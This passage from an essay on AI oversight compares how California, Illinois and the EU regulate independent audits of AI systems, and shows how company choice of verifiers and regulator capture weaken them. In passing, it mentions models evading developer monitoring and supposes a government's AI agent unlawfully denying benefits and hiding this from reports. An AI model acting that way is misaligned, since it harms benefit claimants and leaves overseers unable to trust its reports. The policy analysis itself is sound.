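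A verifier can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as neither payment nor the amount depends on the result. As with the rating agencies' upfront fees, the company can still hire someone else next time. Each verifier reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report what it found at any company.

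These rules resemble Gujarat's old system more than the one that worked. Gujarat also had certified auditors, restrictions on who could audit whom and the threat of removal, but plants still chose and paid auditors who gave false reports. About three in ten plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, even though audits were a legal duty and plants faced the threat of closure. California could still do better, since the agency has yet to write its detailed criteria, but neither law requires the agency to take selection or payment away from the companies.

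### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois went further in one respect. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The audit requirement applies from 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

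Publication is an advantage over California's rules, because customers, journalists and other auditors can read what the auditor concluded and ask why a passage is missing. But the audit checks compliance, in large part with a safety framework that the company wrote itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines that framework as the company's procedures for catastrophic risks, and a concealed crack in a machine part will rarely count as one. The definitions also cover a model that evades its developer's monitoring, but a developer's own loyal agent would have no reason to do that.

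Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough to need an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of scientists, who must be independent of AI developers, can alert the Commission to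 a serious risk.

| | Does a company need an outside audit? | Who sees the findings | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | The company | The auditor can lose its registration |
| California, SB 813 | No | Not specified | The verifier can lose its status |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 if it is large | The public, with redactions | The company can face a penalty of up to $3 million |
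| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate its model | The Commission, in confidence | The company can face a large fine or have to withdraw its model |

When the Commission appoints the experts, the developer doesn't select them or control their access, and the body that receives their findings can stop the model. This covers more of the six parts of independence than the American laws do. But the Commission can appoint experts only when documents aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or when it is investigating a serious risk. In routine evaluations under the code of practice, developers look for outside evaluators themselves.

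### Verifiers that compete in leniency

If companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. Letting companies choose can defeat verification even if every verifier is honest. Suppose ten honest verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous product. The product passes 20% of the time if the manufacturer must accept the first verdict, but 89% of the time if it can try one verifier after another until one approves, and keep the refusals secret. Requiring companies to disclose every verifier they have approached would remove much of this advantage.

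Defenders of private verification reply that a lenient certificate is worth little to a company if nobody believes it. Customers may prefer a product with a strict certificate, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money by trusting a verifier who overlooks defects. This is a good argument when people can trace a harm to its cause. If customers never learn that a defect caused their injuries, they won't sue and the insurer won't have to pay, so neither will object to a lenient verifier.

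The value of a certificate also depends on its legal effect. An early draft of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private regulators to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Such protection gives companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier available. In the final version, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, so a court can give a lenient verifier's report little weight. However, this also gives companies less reason to hire a verifier at all.

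The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation outside the legislature, as the source of the bill. Someone from Fathom also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The state can remove lenient auditors, but that threat deters them only if the state checks often enough, and AB 1405 doesn't provide for random rechecks. The agency may investigate when somebody reports an auditor, but it isn't clear who would report a lenient one. The company has the verdict it wanted, the auditor has been paid, and customers can't see the report. That leaves the audit firm's employees, whom the law sensibly protects from retaliation.

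Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want published studies of the quality of AI audits. AI companies would help pay for these studies, so the researchers would need protection from their funders too.

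Such a body could carry out the rechecks that California's law omits. But American public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Checks and sanctions also work only if there are enough auditors to choose from. A regulator with only three qualified auditors will hesitate to remove even a lenient one. When California's legislature considered AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that the field was still developing and audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*. The legislature later moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, which gives the field time to grow. The delay also means compulsory audits in Illinois will begin a year before California's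 register opens.

### A regulator that goes wrong

If the state selects or licenses supervisors, the problem moves to the state's officials. An agency that learns about AI mainly from AI companies may come to see the issues as they do, even if the companies do its officials no favours. California's working groups could speed this up, because they must include company engineers but the law doesn't guarantee consumer groups a seat. The agency would struggle to write sensible standards without advice from people who have built these systems, but it could publish that advice and explain where it followed it.

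A regulator can also misuse its power. A governor who wanted to protect a company that employs many voters, or punish one that opposed him, could press the agency to remove an auditor whose findings were inconvenient. AB 1405 lets the auditor contest her removal, but the agency sets the procedure. Under the early draft of SB 813, private regulators would have needed the attorney general to renew their status every three years, which would have given them the same reason to please the attorney general as a contractor has to please the company that hires it.

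The conflict is sharpest when the state is the principal. California's Government Operations Agency will register auditors and designate verifiers. It also contains the Department of Technology, which keeps the inventory of high-risk automated systems that the state uses. If a state department used a loyal AI agent to deny benefits unlawfully and keep this out of its reports, the verifiers best qualified to expose it would owe their designation to an agency of the same state government.

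Supporters of state oversight can reply that the auditors in Gujarat demonstrated the fault in private selection, whereas abuse by a regulator is only a possibility. Officials must also follow public procedures, and courts can review their actions. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. Developers that operate in California, Illinois and Europe would have to capture several authorities to escape all scrutiny. This argument is persuasive for a company's agent, but less so for the agent of a government that controls its courts. A foreign authority may also have no access to a system that a government uses only at home.

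Dividing the powers would limit the damage from any one captured body. California already does this to a small extent by leaving accountants to the accountancy board. A state could go further by having one agency accredit auditors, a separate fund pay them, and a third body act on their findings. An official who captured the accrediting agency could then accredit lenient auditors, but couldn't reward them or suppress their findings.

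Assigning auditors at random would prevent both officials and companies from choosing a friendly auditor for a particular company. A corrupt official could still influence which auditors entered the draw, so the list of eligible auditors and the reason for each exclusion would have to be public.
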